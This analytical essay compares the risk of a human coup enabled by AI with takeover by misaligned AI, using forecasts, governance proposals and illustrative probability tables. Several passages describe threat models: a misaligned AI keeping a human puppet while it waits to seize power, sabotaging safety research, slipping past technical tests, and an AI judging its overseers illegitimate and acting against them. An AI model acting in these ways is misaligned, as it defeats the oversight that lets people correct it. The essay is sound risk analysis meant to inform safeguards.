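This gives a threshold of 10% when *q* is 1, as the commenter assumed, and about 53% when *q* is 0.1, as in the table's third row. When *q* is 0, coups are never preferable, however likely AI takeover is. The 10% threshold therefore depends on the assumption that misaligned AI would put a human in charge permanently, which is hard to believe if the AI seeks power for itself.

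A reply to Finnveden disputed that a coup would make AI takeover much less likely, because a coup ends the AI race inside one country but reckless competition with other countries could continue. Finnveden answered that AI able to overthrow a government must already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too, and a leader who had just staged a coup would probably be willing to do so. He conceded that this argument fails if the international race is very close.

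The same reply argued that misaligned AI might wait to take over, using a human leader while it gathers more power. It added that a world where a coup succeeded would probably have neglected alignment too. Almost nobody wants a coup, so a successful one would be evidence of carelessness, and some of the precautions against coups, such as better information security and alignment audits, also reduce the risk of AI takeover.

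Suppose people handle AI carefully in half of all possible futures, and those futures have a 2% chance of a coup attempt and a 10% chance of misaligned AI. In the careless half, the chances are 18% and 30%. The chance of misaligned AI is 20% across all futures but 28% among those with a coup attempt, because nine out of ten attempts happen in careless futures. Now suppose the AI has put the plotter in charge. If a misaligned AI would do that only 10% of the time, the chance that this AI is misaligned drops to about 4%. If it would do so 80% of the time because it is waiting for a better time to act, the chance is about 24%, higher than the 20% before we knew about the coup.

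Finnveden's evidence is therefore strong only if misaligned AI would seize its first opportunity. An AI that controls the whole army has little reason to wait, but one that still needs people to run factories or deal with foreign governments has good reason to wait.

Even if nobody stages a coup, the possibility of one might also make AI takeover more likely. Another reply under the post points out that if the winner of the AI race can gain personal control over everyone else, leaders have more to gain from winning and more to fear from losing. They may then take more risks with alignment.

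### Where to count a puppet ruler

Finnveden recognised that the dispute was partly about definitions. He imagined a leader who believes he is in charge after a coup, while the AI systems that put him there are almost guaranteed to end up in control. They keep him for now because he is useful in international politics. If we call this AI takeover, Finnveden's argument holds, but if we call it human takeover, AI takeover remains quite likely afterwards. He noted that the practical consequences are the same either way.

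The label does change the comparison, though. The numbers in this table are made up.

| | AI ends up in control | AI doesn't end up in control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stages a successful coup | 4% | 7% |
| Nobody stages a successful coup | 6% | 83% |

If the two events were independent, both would happen in about 1% of futures, since 11% × 10% ≈ 1%. The table has 4% because someone plotting a coup can give misaligned AI a chance to take over. The ratio of the two risks depends on how we count that 4%.

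| How we count futures with a puppet ruler | Coup | AI takeover | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| As both | 11% | 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Only as AI takeover | 7% | 10% | 0.7 to 1 |
| Only as a coup | 11% | 6% | 1.8 to 1 |

The chance of at least one takeover is 17% in every row, but which kind is more likely depends on how takeovers are labelled. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could therefore disagree about which risk is greater.

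It isn't clear how Davidson counts these cases in his estimates. When he derived his 10% estimate for a coup, he listed doubts about the AI's loyalty among the obstacles a plotter faces, which suggests that he had a truly loyal AI in mind. But he also told Filan that a deceived president could still carry out a coup, which suggests that such cases count.

The best solution is probably to ask about two dates. A ruler who is an AI's puppet should count as a coup if the question is who governs the country a month after the coup, and as an AI takeover if the question is who controls the world decades later. Even then, people living under the new ruler might not know which had happened until the AI stopped obeying.

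### Would a human ruler be worse?

The commenter's threshold depends on how bad each outcome is, so the arguments about whether human takeover or AI takeover would be worse matter here, even though none of them are evidence about which is more likely.

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson explains why he expects AI to have better values than people on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and ordinary life often still does. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI, and can monitor its behaviour and even its thinking far more closely than anyone can monitor a person's.

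But we should compare the AI systems that would seize power with the people who would, rather than the average AI with the average person, because most AI systems and most people never would. Davidson thinks this comparison makes AI look worse, because its values are more uncertain and its worst cases could be further from the average.

Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores being better. People's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Any person or AI system that scores below −1 seizes power if it can. About 16% of each group scores that low, so the two are equally likely to do so, even though AI systems have better values on average. But the AI systems that would seize power have worse values than the people who would, with an average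 score of about −2.1 compared with −1.5.

Davidson thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on how bad their values are than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. On this view, an AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals.

Davidson also expects the people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and possibly vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI. They would also be more prone to disastrous mistakes. But some people treat others badly to get ahead, and they might behave better once they had everything they wanted. His main worry about AI is that future systems will spend much more of their training on completing tasks and much less on being kind and honest. Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less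 bad than a human coup, so he conceded the one-tenth in his April post for the sake of argument.

Several commenters disagreed. One argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards, so we can learn little from how nice current models are. Another thought that AI takeover was much more likely to lead to human extinction, since hardly anyone wants to kill everybody. A third replied that this has never been tested, because no human has had enough power. Past conquerors needed other people, whom a ruler could replace with advanced AI.

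Commenters also disagreed about whether human rule would be easier to recover from than AI rule. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart. But Davidson's side makes the good point that the ruler could ask superintelligent AI how to stay in power and perhaps even how to avoid dying.

Someone who took over with AI might also have values no worse than the average person's, because taking over might require less political scheming and more technical understanding than past dictators needed.

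If human takeover is half as bad as AI takeover, the commenter's threshold rises from 10% to 50%, even if misaligned AI always hands over power. If Davidson is right that human takeover is at least as bad, replacing AI takeover with human takeover gains nothing, so even certainty of an AI takeover would not justify a coup.

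## How the pace of AI progress changes the comparison

"Short timelines" can mean quite different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six meanings, from the date when AI first has some particular ability to the date when everyone is dead. Three quantities matter for comparing coups with AI takeovers: when AI can do most AI research, how fast it improves after that, and when armies and governments come to rely on it. The two dates could be years apart. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution reposted, Davidson said AI is a lot better at coding and research than at controlling robots, so a company might automate its own laboratory long before anyone automates an army.

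The pace of progress changes the ratio between the two risks only if it helps one kind of takeover more than the other.

| Change | Coup | Misaligned AI takeover | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research sooner | More likely, mainly by the company route | More likely, because researchers have less time to solve alignment | Could go either way |
| AI improves faster after that | More likely, through exclusive access | More likely, because developers have less time to notice misalignment | Rises if alignment is easy, falls if it is hard |
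| Armies and governments rely on AI later | Less likely, mainly by the head-of-state route | Less likely, but by a smaller amount | Falls |

### When AI does the research

Hundreds of people help to build a new model at a leading AI company, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that obedient AI systems could replace all these potential witnesses. The danger is smaller if AI replaces teams one by one and people still oversee each of them, because it is then harder for one person to tamper with the whole model. Forethought describes a worse scenario in which some engineers want the AI that replaces them to refuse unethical instructions, but managers successfully argue that this would harm productivity. The AI therefore obeys any legal instruction, which might include planting a secret loyalty in its successor.

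Companies had partly automated their AI research and development by late 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The estimate is rough because it relies on Claude's own ratings.

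A plotter would care less about AI's average ability than about its ability at a few particular tasks, such as choosing the training data and testing the model for hidden behaviour. People could still be doing those tasks when AI leads most of the others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how uneven the progress is. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. If a secret project needed five tasks of average difficulty, and the results were independent, agents would complete all five unaided about 2% of the time, since 0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02. They could try again after a failure, but a plotter in late 2026 would probably still have needed human accomplices.

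People already see very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. Spending might not expose a plot either, because some of OpenAI's top researchers use up to $23,000 of AI a day, and an executive's side project of that size could look like ordinary work. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as the company's own risk teams, so some people would again be in a position to notice a plot.

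The lack of witnesses also helps a misaligned AI, which could sabotage safety research or pass its goals on to its successors unnoticed. But colleagues are a better defence against human plotters than against a scheming AI, because plotters have to recruit them or hide from them, while the AI mostly has to get past technical tests. Losing these witnesses therefore probably makes coups more likely relative to AI takeovers.

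The early date probably has the opposite effect. Alignment may depend on discoveries nobody has made yet, whereas a company can simply require two people to approve every change to a model. If AI research is automated in 2027 instead of 2037, alignment researchers lose ten years they might have needed. People trying to prevent coups also lose ten years, but some of their measures take only months.

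### How a small lead becomes a large one

The first company to automate AI research will improve its models faster than its rivals until they catch up. Davidson thinks a company with a small lead could then have the best AI to itself for perhaps a year. Its leaders would have exclusive access without having to arrange it.

The gap between the best models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how far ahead the leading developers are. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated how long open-weight models took to match scores that frontier models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models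 can complete.

Whether that is a big lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, the leader can therefore do tasks about 1.7 times as long:

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the length doubled every month instead, the same lag would put the leader ahead by a factor of 21:

2^(4.4 / 1) ≈ 21

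A fast takeoff can turn a small lead in time into an enormous lead in capability, even if rivals never fall further behind in time. At the 2026 pace of progress, a legislature whose model is four months behind the president's has nearly as good an adviser, but in a fast takeoff its model might be too weak to analyze a coup plan made with the president's.

The gap between public models is an imperfect guide to the gap that matters for a coup. Executives can use their companies' internal models before anyone else. But a rival company is better placed than an open-weight developer to check the leader's work, and the top two companies may be less than 93 days apart.

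Theft could shrink the lead. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that China will probably be able to steal the method for training an AI that can replace human researchers, and maybe the model itself. Such a theft would make it harder for an American company to dominate the world, but it wouldn't help Congress or the courts resist a coup at home. It would also give China's leaders the same opportunity.

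Even a very large lead might not put one person in charge. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario with a very fast takeoff. If developers align the AI, power goes by default to a group of 10 to 99 technology executives and American officials, who are too divided to become a crushing dictatorship. This would be a human takeover on a broad definition, but not necessarily a coup.

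### Less time to notice misalignment

Davidson's optimism about alignment depends on each generation of AI helping to align the next. If AI goes through six generations between matching human experts and far exceeding them, and developers need three months to test each one, proper testing would take 18 months. If competition forces them to finish in a year, they would have to skip a third of the testing.

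AI could run the tests faster, but developers would then have to trust the AI running them. A rival's AI might be too far behind to check the results, so the lead that gives a coup plotter exclusive access can also help a misaligned AI avoid detection.

Fast AI progress also gives a coup plotter less time to check the AI for unintended goals, since an executive may have to act within weeks, before a rival catches up. A larger share of coups in a fast takeoff would therefore rely on AI that only seems loyal.

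If alignment is easy, skipping a third of the tests does little harm, and a fast takeoff mainly concentrates power in the leading company, which makes coups more likely relative to AI takeovers. If alignment is hard, the skipped tests may be the ones that would have found the problem. Lifland and colleagues think companies are "not on track" to align an AI that can replace their researchers. If they are right, a fast takeoff in the next few years would make an AI takeover more likely relative to a coup.

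### When armies and governments rely on AI

Slow military automation delays coups that need robot soldiers. It also delays takeovers in which misaligned AI turns the same robots on everyone.

Whether slower AI progress delays an AI-enabled coup more than a takeover by misaligned AI depends on the order of events. Drones that simply follow orders could help a president seize power years before any AI can scheme. Davidson said in July 2025 that fairly limited military AI might be enough for a coup if the president supported it and pressed the rest of the armed forces not to intervene. He also thought that AI systems of that time could already do a lot of surveillance and online censorship, which would speed up democratic backsliding without giving one person complete control. If armies and governments automate before AI can scheme, a coup using AI could be possible several years before a misaligned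 AI takeover is.

If superhuman AI comes first, presidents lose that head start. The remaining routes, such as hacking, persuasion and inventing new weapons, depend on the AI's own abilities. A company's leader could use them, but so could a misaligned AI.

In late 2026, the automation of AI research was further along than the automation of the army. Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating in October 2027, and in some of the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, AI will have replaced human AI researchers before then. But automating research could also speed up the automation of the army, because superhuman AI could design the robots that armies have been waiting for. Forethought also expects military competition to encourage rushed automation.

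### One presidential term

Davidson expects the risk of an AI-enabled coup to arise and be resolved within four years, with no election in between. His 10% estimate is therefore for a risk concentrated in that short period rather than spread evenly over 30 years.

| How the 10% is spread | Risk per year | Risk in a four-year term |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 30 years | 0.35% | 1.4% |
| All within one four-year term | 2.6% | 10% |

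On Davidson's view, the 1.4% is much too low for the term in which the danger comes and too high for every other term.

Spreading the risk of a coup evenly over time can also distort the comparison with AI takeover. Suppose someone gives a coup a 10% chance over 30 years and AI takeover a 10% chance over the next decade. At an even rate, the chance of a coup in that decade is about 3.5%, so AI takeover looks nearly three times as likely. But if both dangers come with superhuman AI, and it arrives within the decade, nearly all of the coup's 10% falls in that decade too, which makes the two about equally likely.

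The claim that no election would intervene is less secure. The United States elects a president every four years, so a four-year period can avoid a presidential election only if it starts just after one. In Davidson's example of a fast path, the coup comes two years after AI research is automated. If those two years start at a random time, they have a 50% chance of containing no presidential election, but they always contain a congressional one. A one-year period has a 75% chance of containing no presidential election and a 50% chance of containing neither kind of election.

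Davidson acknowledged that politicians try to stay popular between elections because they care about future votes. But this doesn't restrain a president who expects robots to make votes irrelevant. Elections restrain a chief executive or a misaligned AI less, because voters can stop them only by choosing politicians who will regulate AI companies. A short transition therefore removes a protection that works best against heads of state.

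### The forecasts of November 2026

In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic. It found that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

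Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of its researchers' work. AI improves because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, the rate of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of the work, so doubling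 the rate takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times as much.

Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes researchers about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that it makes them about 12 times as fast. The takeoff could be very fast if better AI keeps speeding up the research that improves it, but it could slow down again if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI improves.

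Lifland and colleagues now think that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The group gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A few months earlier, the author with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

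Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or other data from Anthropic. One extrapolates the staff's reports of their own productivity, and another extrapolates Claude's ratings of automation levels. The list also includes a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in around a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating AI research by itself.

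Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is not far below 50%, and warns against plans that would fail if it took longer. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano's warning is only about takeover by AI, but the very rapid progress he expects would also make a human coup possible sooner.

These forecasts are mainly evidence that superhuman AI is more likely to arrive soon, which raises the near-term probability of both a human coup and an AI takeover. They also make a fast takeoff more plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether armies will be automated in time to matter. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 and the decisive events follow within a year, much of the dangerous period will fall between the congressional elections of November 2026 and the presidential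 election of November 2028, which would largely justify Davidson's worry about elections.

### A short transition and a long one

In the short transition, AI takes one year to go from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. One company is a few months ahead, which gives it far better AI than anyone else, and people still do most of the army's work. In the long transition, the same improvement takes 15 years. Several companies remain close in AI capability, and the army automates its work before AI far exceeds human experts.

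All the numbers in the table are illustrative. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps in its own chain, and the two coup routes are independent.

| Premise | Short transition | Long transition |
|---|---|---|
| A company leader has a real opportunity | 60% | 15% |
| The leader attempts a coup | 30% | 30% |
| The attempt succeeds | 40% | 30% |
| **Coup by the company route** | **7.2%** | **1.4%** |
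| A head of state has a real opportunity | 30% | 50% |
| The head of state attempts a coup | 40% | 40% |
| The attempt succeeds | 40% | 40% |
| **Coup by the head-of-state route** | **4.8%** | **8.0%** |
| **Coup by either route** | **11.7%** | **9.2%** |
| Powerful AI is misaligned and seeks power | 40% | 25% |
| Developers don't notice in time | 70% | 30% |
| The AI seizes power | 60% | 50% |
| **Misaligned AI takeover** | **16.8%** | **3.8%** |
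| **Ratio of coup to AI takeover** | **0.7 to 1** | **2.5 to 1** |

The total risk of a coup hardly differs between the short and long transitions, but the likely leader does. In the short transition, the company's chief executive is the greater danger, because the company has a lead over its rivals and there are few witnesses. In the long one, the president is the greater danger, because rival companies can check each other and a president has years to fill the army with obedient machines. The risk of AI takeover changes much more, falling in the long transition because developers have time to find and correct misalignment.

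A coup can be more likely than AI takeover even in the short transition. If the chance that powerful AI is misaligned is 10% instead of 40%, the chance of AI takeover falls to 4.2%, and a coup is almost three times as likely as that. With the table's other numbers unchanged, the two events are equally likely when the chance of misalignment is about 28% in the short transition and about 62% in the long one. So if the chance is 45% at either speed, AI takeover is more likely in the short transition and a coup is more likely in the long one.

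The 8% for heads of state in the long transition is also the easiest number in the table to change, because 15 years would include at least three presidential elections. If Congress used that time to pass effective limits on military AI, and those limits cut a president's chance of a real opportunity for a coup from 50% to 10%, the total risk of a coup would be about 2.9%. AI takeover would then be slightly more likely than a coup, even in the long transition.

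## How the governance of developers and governments changes the comparison

Limits on military AI mainly obstruct a president. Other safeguards obstruct a chief executive or a misaligned AI, and a few hinder one plotter while helping another. A safeguard changes the ratio between the two risks only if it cuts one of them by a larger proportion:

new ratio = old ratio × (1 − cut in coup risk) / (1 − cut in AI takeover risk)

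If a coup and an AI takeover each start with a 10% chance, a safeguard that cuts the first risk by half and the second by a fifth lowers them to 5% and 8%. A coup is then about 0.6 times as likely as an AI takeover.

Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low if people start work on them now. Davidson's 10% estimate therefore depends partly on how much of that work he expects to get done.

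### Rules about what an AI should refuse

Developers write documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution, and train the models to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to forbid models from helping with a coup, getting around a developer's security or planting a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties need their own rule because planting one may not break any law.

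*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also estimated the risk of AI takeover from six premises. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, California Law Review). The constitution also lists takeover by AI and takeover by people using AI, including Anthropic's employees, among the most catastrophic outcomes.

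If the training works, this rule makes a coup attempt less likely to succeed, because the plotter's AI refuses to help, as a human accomplice might have. For AI takeover, the constitution bears on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build aligned AI, but writing down the intended goals is the easy part of that problem.

Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI can conflict with preventing a human coup. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of the document, lists first that Claude shouldn't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. That protects people from a Claude with bad values, but the overseer might be the person plotting a coup. An AI that accepts every order from the top is ideal for a coup, but if it often judges its overseers illegitimate, they will find it hard to correct when its judgement is wrong.

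The conflict is mild if the AI only declines to help, since people can still retrain it or switch it off, but it becomes more serious if the AI also acts against its overseers. Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup, and a misaligned AI could abuse that permission.

The people an AI developer's constitution restrains can also rewrite it. An article in Lawfare points out that a political constitution limits rulers in order to protect the ruled, and that Anthropic's document doesn't attempt this. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because circumstances will change and the current draft will need correcting. He is probably right, but if the document stays easy to amend, the rule is a weak defence against a chief executive who can order a new version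 and train the next model on it.

Even a model that follows the rules may not detect a plot, because lobbying is legal and a search for software vulnerabilities looks the same whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review them for patterns across many conversations. This works only if the plotter needs a lot of help from the AI, and in a military system one bad response might be enough.

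### Limits on models without safeguards

Rules don't constrain someone who can use a version of the model that never refuses. Forethought considers senior executives the greatest threat here, because they may have access to such versions or be able to demand it. It also suggests that a leader might get the idea of a coup from an unrestricted, superintelligent model that identified seizing power as the best way to achieve the leader's goals. Restricting access could therefore prevent some coup attempts and make others fail.

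A company could log all use of unrestricted models, require several people to approve it, or create such models only for particular tests and delete them afterwards. It could make secret loyalties harder to plant by having different teams write the model's rules, turn them into training data and train the model. It could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model and keep copies in several places, so that anyone could check the model for tampering.

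How a company chooses its reviewers makes a big difference. Suppose any given colleague has a 3% chance of agreeing to approve malicious code. If the company assigns the reviewer at random, the plotter has a 3% chance of getting a willing one. If the plotter can safely sound out 30 colleagues and pick the reviewer, the chance of finding someone is:

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

These controls do little against a president, who can openly ask for unrestricted models. Davidson told Filan that no explicit checks stop the executive branch from demanding them. The equivalent safeguard against a president is a contract in which the company sets terms for how the government may use its AI, preferably with technical limits that the government can't remove on its own.

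The same controls make it harder for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successor. But researchers often fine-tune models (train them a little further), which can remove safeguards by accident or on purpose, and a company that restricts fine-tuning too tightly would slow its alignment research. The controls therefore probably reduce the risk of a company coup by a larger proportion than they reduce the risk of AI takeover.

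### Audits and the danger of moving the risk

An audit for hidden loyalties is most useful against a coup from inside an AI company, because a president can openly demand that an AI be loyal to him or her. Forethought wants independent auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code behind both, including its change history. If a company won't allow this, its own staff could run the deeper audit while outsiders run a shallower one, though this works least well when the staff's employer is the one plotting the coup.

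Such audits should also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Researchers developed the methods while studying misalignment, and a good search for hidden goals might find them whether or not a person put them there.

Hadshar is more cautious, warning in the summary of her interview with Qureshi that measures aimed at power grabs, such as these audits, could shift the risk from one actor to another without reducing the total. For example, successful audits might persuade a government that military AI is safe to deploy quickly. The AI would have no secret loyalty to a company's chief executive, but it might still obey illegal orders from the president.

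Suppose the chance of a coup is 6% by the company route and 4% by the head-of-state route, and that only one can succeed. If audits cut the company risk to 2% but faster military automation raises the head-of-state risk to 7%, the total falls only from 10% to 9%. If the audits missed accidental misalignment, the faster automation would also make AI takeover more likely.

Hadshar prefers measures that would help no matter who is plotting. She prioritizes AI tools for checking facts and making forecasts, which would help people notice power becoming concentrated. The tools would help less against a misaligned AI, and not at all if they ran on that AI.

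### Who gets the information

Transparency helps against both risks. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their AI models can do, including models used only internally, and who is using the most computing power and for what. Davidson told Filan that monitoring large amounts of computing power would help to catch both kinds of takeover. Someone worried about misalignment would look for AI running without permission, while someone worried about a coup would want to know what the authorised AI is doing and for whom.

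Disclosure can make a coup more likely if only the president's officials receive the information, because they would learn which company had capabilities useful for a coup and the president's opponents would not. Forethought therefore recommends telling independent auditors, legislators from all the major parties and many of the developer's employees, and redacting information only where auditors have confirmed that this is appropriate.

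The same problem affects other kinds of government oversight. A government that can block a dangerous model can also threaten to block a safe one until the company removes its safeguards. A government that is a company's biggest customer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Each power restrains a company's chief executive but gives a president more leverage. Oversight that involves courts and the legislature keeps most of the restraint on the chief executive and avoids much of the president's added leverage. Forethought also recommends contracts that let either the company or the government veto an especially dangerous project.

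### Access for courts, legislatures and evaluators

In Forethought's analysis, a capability useful for a coup is most dangerous when only one person or organisation has access to it. Giving nobody access prevents misuse only if the safeguards are impossible to get around, since otherwise one person might still gain access. If many have access, they can check each other, though terrorists and hostile states may be among them.

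How widely AI should be shared therefore depends on the capability. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, preferably with the public. It would give hacking tools first to the people who secure important systems, but not to executives or the staff best placed to plant a loyalty in a model. It would give employees and auditors access to AI that does AI research, and put weapons research under several government bodies at once. Hadshar also told Qureshi that the legislature, the courts and investigative journalists should have frontier AI.

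Shared access removes the exclusive access that a company plot needs. It does less against a president who already controls an automated army. It could make AI takeover less likely, because more people could notice a model's faults, or more likely, because a misaligned model would be running in more places. If Congress, the courts and the president all consult the same misaligned model, it could mislead all three.

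### AI that obeys the law

Training AI to obey the law mainly protects against a coup by a president. Forethought suggests that military AI should refuse illegal orders and perhaps never fire on its own country's citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any insurrection by humans. Autonomous weapons could still fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and AI systems at home. Forethought also proposes two ways to stop one person from controlling too many machines. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that orders still have to pass through people, or orders to large groups could need approval from several officials, possibly with a court able to veto them.

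Requiring several officials to approve an order works as a safeguard only if they are independent. If five officials must approve an unlawful order and each has a 50% chance of doing so, it passes about 3% of the time. If the president has replaced them with loyalists who each have a 90% chance of approving it, it passes 59% of the time.

Filan worried that AI could make people follow the law too strictly. He joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, because the Constitution mentions an army and a navy but no air force. His more serious example was that the United States exists because colonies illegally broke away from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a sensible version of law-following AI might lock in too much. If California declared independence illegally but with wide support, an automated army would have to respond in some way, and its designers would have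 influenced that response whether or not they had thought about it.

Davidson suggested that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without that condition, judges who had joined a coup could rule it lawful. Law-following AI is therefore weakest against leaders like Chávez, who change the courts and the law before they need anyone to break the law.

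Another proposal is to fit autonomous weapons with a remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This would help against misaligned AI and secret loyalties, but whoever controls the switch could use it to stage a coup. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10% of the machines if the rest did nothing, so a plotter who could turn off the other 90% might not need their loyalty. Dividing control between suppliers would be safer. Davidson gave Filan the example of a robot that OpenAI's system operates and Anthropic's system can shut down.

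### One central project or several regulated ones

Davidson told Filan that most safeguards help with both risks, and that the main conflict is over whether to merge the leading AI developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, examines this choice. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person.

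Competing developers each have a reason to release a model before a rival does, even if they would like more time to test it. The safety case for a single Western project is partly that it wouldn't have that reason. It could also pool the developers' computing power to get further ahead of China, then use the extra lead to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. It might also protect its models from theft better, because it would have fewer systems to guard and the government's best security.

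Each of these benefits could be small. China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal the American model. If pooling adds six months to a one-year lead and China's response takes away eight, the lead shrinks to ten months. It might also be politically hard to slow down a project whose purpose was to beat China. Competition has some safety benefits too, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. Governments could keep those benefits and use regulation to limit the worst of the racing.

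A single project would more clearly raise the risk of a coup. It would have no rivals to expose a secret loyalty in its AI, and no competition forcing it to sell its best AI to others. The armed forces would depend on it for all their AI, so one hidden flaw could affect every system. A president could also work more closely with one project than with five.

Close ties between AI developers and governments may be the greatest danger, because the same few people could control both the best AI and the army. That would remove the main obstacle to a coup by either group.

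Davidson nevertheless conceded to Filan that a very carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup below its 2025 level, because the existing protections were so poor. He thought several regulated projects would reduce it further. The rules for a central project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, forbid it to lobby politicians, and require the legislature to approve its senior appointments. But Forethought notes that such rules are easier to reverse than competition. A company in a competitive market has to offer good products to survive, whereas a monopoly has to do so only while someone enforces the rules.

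The numbers in this table are invented, but the coup column follows Davidson's ranking. The total assumes that the two events never both happen.

| Arrangement | Coup | AI takeover | At least one | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects with few rules | 10% | 10% | 20% | 1 to 1 |
| One project with weak checks | 20% | 9% | 29% | 2.2 to 1 |
| One project with strong checks | 7% | 7% | 14% | 1 to 1 |
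| Several projects with strong regulation | 4% | 8% | 12% | 0.5 to 1 |

Life would be very different under the two arrangements with a ratio of 1 to 1, so the ratio alone is a poor guide to policy. A single project with strong checks would be better than several regulated ones in this comparison if it could reduce the risk of AI takeover to below 5%. Someone who thinks racing causes most of the danger from misalignment could reasonably expect that. Davidson and Hadshar don't expect it, and they conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance, though they are very uncertain.

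In a Forethought podcast from January 2026, Hadshar and her colleague Fin Moorhouse discuss an arrangement between these extremes, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. As Qureshi summarises it, an international body would govern the work but contract it out to several competing developers. That would preserve some independent checks while giving governments a way to coordinate.

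### How much safety effort changes the risk of AI takeover

Developers' conduct can greatly change the risk of AI takeover. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of effort. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to safely use AI that may be misaligned.

In Plan A, countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on a controlled transition. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that otherwise shows little interest in safety, and in Plan E almost nobody works on it. Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

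| | AI takeover | Coup, held at 10% | Ratio of coup to AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 7% | 10% | 1.4 to 1 |
| Plan E | 75% | 10% | 0.13 to 1 |

A coup is somewhat more likely than AI takeover under Plan A, but AI takeover is 7.5 times as likely as a coup under Plan E. On these figures, the effort developers and governments put into safety can change the ratio by a factor of almost 11.

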